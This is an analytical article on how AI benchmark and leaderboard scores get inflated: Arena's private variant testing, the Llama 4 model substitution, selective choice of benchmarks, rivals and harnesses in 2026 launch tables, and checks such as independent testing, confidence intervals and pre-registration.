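Arena argued that the bias quickly disappears because its users keep voting. This is true in the long run if the public model is the one that users tested. Suppose a developer picks the best of 27 identical variants after 3,000 votes each, and the winner's score is 13 points too high because of luck. Another 3,000 votes on the winner would not be skewed by that luck, so the combined score would be only about 6 points too high. Discarding the earlier votes would remove the error at once.

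But developers announce their scores at launch, before there are any fresh votes. Later votes could not have corrected Llama 4's advertised score, because Meta released a different model from the one that had earned it. The public version needed a separate score.

Luck in choosing among 27 variants probably explains little of the fall from 2nd to 32nd place. It would add about 13 points if each variant received 3,000 votes, or 22 if each received 1,000. In the Aya trials, 17 points spanned four places and 38 points spanned nine, although the spacing between models may differ elsewhere on the leaderboard. Most of the gap between the two Mavericks more likely came from tuning one of them to please voters. This is closer to Goodhart's law than to the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, because the experimental version's score may well have accurately measured what Arena's users liked but was a poor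 guide to the model that people could download.

Private testing can also help with such tuning, because developers receive the prompts that users send to their models. Singh and colleagues increased their share of the prompts from 5.9% to 19.4% by going from one variant to three. They trained three versions of a model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena, the model's win rate against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. Its accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, fell slightly.

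Arena pointed out that a language model, not human voters, judges the answers on Arena-Hard, so the experiment does not show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. But if training on such data does help there, new votes would not remove the advantage, because the model would really be better at answering the kinds of prompts Arena's users write.

### Could everyone do it?

Arena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said any developer could test as many variants as Arena had capacity for, and large companies tested more because they built more models. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and only one from Reka, a small company, and concluded that only some developers had known about private testing.

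Arena also said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promised that a future version of the policy would explicitly allow every developer to test multiple variants, which suggests the existing policy had not made this clear.

Allowing every developer to test many variants and publish only the best score would not make the scores accurate. If each developer published the best of 27 equally good variants, all their scores would be too high by about the same amount, so the ranking would still be largely correct. But if one company tests 27 variants and another tests one, the first company gets an unfair advantage in the ranking.

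### Arena's rules now

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish the score of every variant and limit how many each developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. As of October 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allow developers to test multiple variants anonymously, subject to capacity. Arena shares the results with them privately, and they may withdraw a variant before the test is complete. But once Arena starts testing a public model, it finishes the test and publishes the score.

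Arena has taken further steps to prevent another substitution like Meta's. A developer can now get a leaderboard score up to two weeks before a model's full release, but must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Arena added this requirement between mid-2025, when LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* did not include it, and 30 April 2026, the date of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

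Arena relies on a warning label to deal with lucky scores. In its reply to the paper, it said it planned to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to keep the mark until 2,000 new votes had come in. Under the broader rule it introduced on 18 September 2025, recorded in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena labels a score "preliminary" if the model went through any anonymous testing before its release, and removes the label after "enough fresh votes", without giving a number. Arena doesn't require anyone to publish how many variants the developer tried, so a reader who sees a preliminary score can't tell whether selecting a lucky variant added nothing or 20 points.

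## Selective reporting in model launches since Llama 4, and ways to check it

A developer launching a model can see the scores before choosing which benchmarks, rival models and test conditions to report. These choices can change which model looks best, but outsiders can rarely tell whether the scores influenced the choices.

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models and reported scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Marie (2026) noted in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that someone who saw only the published scores might think Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model for such work, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind. The table compares the DeepSWE scores in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

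| Model | Meta's table | OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 75.4% | not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | not listed | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | not listed | 73.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 73.0% | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | not listed | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | not listed | 67.4% |

DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, according to the developer site Tenten, so Muse Spark's lead over GPT-6 Astra is about one and a half tasks. *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE* lists the benchmark's published 95% confidence intervals for earlier models, which are ±4 or 5 points for the leaders. If the September scores are about as precise, the top five models are too close to rank. Fable 5.1's 8-point deficit is probably too large to be due to chance. Anthropic published that score itself, which suggests that developers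 don't hide every weak result.

### Which benchmarks to report

Developers can choose from many benchmarks when they report results. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) found 416 candidate benchmarks in the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) collected 5,371 scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, about a tenth of the possible combinations. Developers may have withheld some of the missing scores because they were bad, but many are probably missing because nobody ran the test.

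The choice of which benchmarks to report matters even if every score is exact, because models have different strengths. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compared 34 models on SWE-bench Verified, which asks them to fix real software bugs, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Google's models averaged about 12 points higher in science than Anthropic's at the same coding score. A developer that reports only its stronger subject can therefore gain far more than it would from a score raised by luck.

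Launch tables overlap only partly. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) started from the headline tables of five release reports, by Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese developers Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. They kept benchmarks that appeared in at least two reports, reasoning that a test several developers had chosen was not a one-off pick. This criterion is lenient, since a benchmark could meet it and still be missing from three of the five reports.

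The September launches had few benchmarks in common. Of the eleven in Meta's table, only three also appear both in OpenAI's tables and among the capability tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1: DeepSWE, OSWorld 2.0 (which tests whether a model can operate a computer), and AutomationBench (which tests models on business workflows).

The eleven benchmarks Meta chose include five on which Muse Spark 1.3 trailed at least one rival, and the model trailed both rivals on Meta's own internal index. On OSWorld 2.0, the winner depends on the metric. Opus 5 leads by 68.3% to 66.9% if partly completed tasks earn partial credit, but Muse Spark leads by 32.0% to 31.4% if only finished tasks count. Meta published both results. If it had published only the second, readers would have seen a win without knowing that it depended on the choice of metric.

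### Which rivals to include

Meta compared Muse Spark 1.3 with GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 but left out Fable 5, which was already available in July, and Fable 5.1, which had come out a day earlier. The omission did not help Meta on DeepSWE, where both Fable models scored lower than Opus 5, although it looks suspicious.

OpenAI left out Muse Spark 1.3, so GPT-6 Astra has the highest DeepSWE score in OpenAI's table. Lack of time doesn't explain the omission well, because the table includes Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash from the same week.

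The earlier launch of Muse Spark 1.1 is a clearer case of selective reporting. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta said the model beat older OpenAI and Anthropic models in some areas, but that Meta did not say how it compared with their latest ones. The model trailed the newest models from both companies on one coding leaderboard.

### Which harness, and how many attempts

Differences in test conditions can affect scores much more than differences between models. Marie pointed out that Opus 5 scored 26.9% on AutomationBench in Anthropic's figures and 50.3% in Meta's. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 49.6% in Meta's tests, which is slightly below Meta's figure for Opus 5 but almost twice Anthropic's. For the same reason, nobody can sensibly compare Muse Spark's score with the 41.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra.

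A well-known precedent dates from December 2023, when Google advertised an MMLU score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra beside 86.4% for GPT-4. Gemini Ultra's score used 32 sampled answers per question. GPT-4's came from a simpler method, under which Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%.

In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar environments, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%. OpenAI says in a footnote that it ran Astra in its own harness, which changes two settings. A commenter on kibae's forum thread *GPT-6 Astra* quoted an estimate from the benchmark's scorecard that Sol would score about 30% in that harness. If that estimate is right, the harness accounts for about 22 points of the 92-point gap, which still leaves a large improvement of about 70 points.

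The number of attempts allowed also affects a score. On SRE-Bench, which tests reverse engineering of software, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI labelled both figures clearly.

It also reported each model's highest score across effort levels, which set how much a model reasons before answering. More effort often produces better answers, so this mostly shows each model at its best. But if two levels are equally good, reporting the higher score would add a little over 1 point on average on DeepSWE by chance alone, roughly the gap between Astra and Muse Spark.

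Choosing the highest score can also favour rivals. For the first Muse Spark, Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* used the better of each rival's published score and Meta's own measurement, except on coding and agent benchmarks, where it generally used the published score.

### When to retire a benchmark

Developers often have good reasons to drop old benchmarks. Once every leading model scores close to 100%, a test can no longer distinguish between them. The six models in OpenAI's September table scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. The test has 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

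Other benchmarks turn out to be faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and cited two of its tasks as examples of unreliable grading. Wang and colleagues report that their AI auditor flagged the same two tasks without seeing OpenAI's explanation. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the benchmark was faulty. By September, the benchmark was missing from OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's list of capability tests for Fable 5.1.

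Newer benchmarks can have more faults than older ones. Wang and colleagues audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7% of them. When they examined only the task definitions, they found major faults in 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (about 4%) and 85 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro (about 12%), a newer benchmark for which Anthropic reports scores. These rates are approximate, because human reviewers fully confirmed only 73% of a sample of the major faults.

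Retiring a benchmark is more suspicious if the developer announces it just after its newest model has done badly on it. The developer could remove most of the doubt by reporting scores on the old benchmark one more time, alongside scores on its replacement.

### When an outside score is much lower

A poor result on an independent index does not prove that a developer selected its own results. In *Muse Wonder* (October 2026), Meta claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools to work through many steps. The testing company Artificial Analysis later gave Muse Wonder 44 on its Intelligence Index (*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...*, November 2026) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 65 (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, November 2026).

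A 21-point gap is almost certainly not luck, but the index measures more than agent tasks. *Behold Mythos!* lists factual recall and academic reasoning among the index's components in June 2026, so a model could lead on agent tasks and do much worse on the rest. Artificial Analysis also tested the standard Muse Wonder rather than the more capable Muse Wonder Full, and Fable 5.2 came out four weeks after Meta made its claim. Testing the claim would require running the models available in October on the same agent tasks in the same harness.

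The first Muse Spark had a similar gap on a single benchmark. According to *Life After Llama*, Artificial Analysis measured it at 39.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, while Meta reported 58%. Artificial Analysis used the model's "thinking" mode and Meta used its "contemplating" mode, so both scores may be accurate.

### Do models do better on the benchmarks that developers publicise?

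*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of optimisation or strategic reporting across the industry. Three of the five researchers worked at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the study and was one of the developers it examined.

They counted a benchmark as publicised if any of eight large developers had ever reported a score on it. To keep the difficulty similar, they used only benchmarks created since 2024. This left 9 publicised benchmarks, which they compared with the 10 unpublicised ones that had scores for the most models. Their statistical model predicts the score of AI model m on benchmark b as

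score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α controls how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty.

Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability once from the publicised benchmarks and once from the others. The two estimates would normally be on different scales, so they put one "anchor" benchmark in both groups to link the scales, then repeated the procedure with other anchors.

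On average, models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks. At Ho and colleagues' estimate of 0.55 units a year, this is about two and a half months of progress, which is closer to a fifth of a year than the sixth they report. Depending on the anchor, 10% to 37% of random divisions of the benchmarks produced a difference at least as large, so the result was not statistically significant.

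With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. The average p-value of 0.22 is roughly compatible with a true difference of 0.3 units, which is more than half a year's progress.

A more serious weakness is that the design estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability from the same scores. If training for publicised benchmarks raised every model's scores on them, the calculation could produce lower difficulty estimates for those benchmarks and leave the capability estimates almost unchanged. The anchor does not prevent this, because it fixes the difficulty of only one benchmark.

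The test is weak evidence against widespread training for benchmarks, and it provides hardly any evidence about selective reporting in launch tables. A benchmark counts as publicised once one developer reports one score on it, so the test would not detect another developer withholding a bad result. It also does not cover which rivals a developer chose or how the developer tested them.

### Ways to check

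The most practical check is for outsiders to run a fixed set of benchmarks on every model in the same way, so that developers cannot choose the tests or the rivals. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but Astra ranked fourth of six on the Artificial Analysis index in OpenAI's own table.

Outside evaluators still have to choose the benchmarks, and they revise them. OpenAI's table used version 4.1.1 of the index, and scores from different versions may not be comparable. The choice of benchmarks seems to matter less for long-term trends than for close rankings. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped benchmarks at random, their estimate of annual progress mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units.

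Independent tests are also slow and expensive. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* reports that they appear weeks to months after a launch. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites a cost of $40,000 to run nine models once on nine benchmarks.

Publishing every run would cost a developer much less, because it has already paid for the tests. Readers could then see the results that a launch table left out, including those of unreleased variants like the ones Meta tested before Llama 4. The record should also preserve corrections. Marie quoted a score of 42.0% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from OpenAI's launch table, but the table later showed 44.5%.

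Confidence intervals would discourage readers from taking a 1.3-point lead seriously and show when a lead is too large to be luck. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%. According to Vellum, a software company, Anthropic reported standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points, so the gap is about four times its own standard error. But an interval does not account for a developer picking the best of several scores or running a rival model in a worse harness.

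Pre-registration deals with selection more directly. A developer could name the benchmarks, rival models, harness and number of attempts before testing the final model, then publish all the results. This would be most valuable when results affect safety decisions, as in tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Fable 5.1's underlying model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace rare experts. A plan published beforehand could have stated which results would lead to the opposite conclusion.

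The plan would also need to specify what would make a test invalid. In Anthropic's test of a model's ability to run online influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored in the range associated with a higher risk tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. The objection is reasonable, but the targets would have been simulated whatever the score, so Anthropic could have said before the test how much weight it would give a high score.
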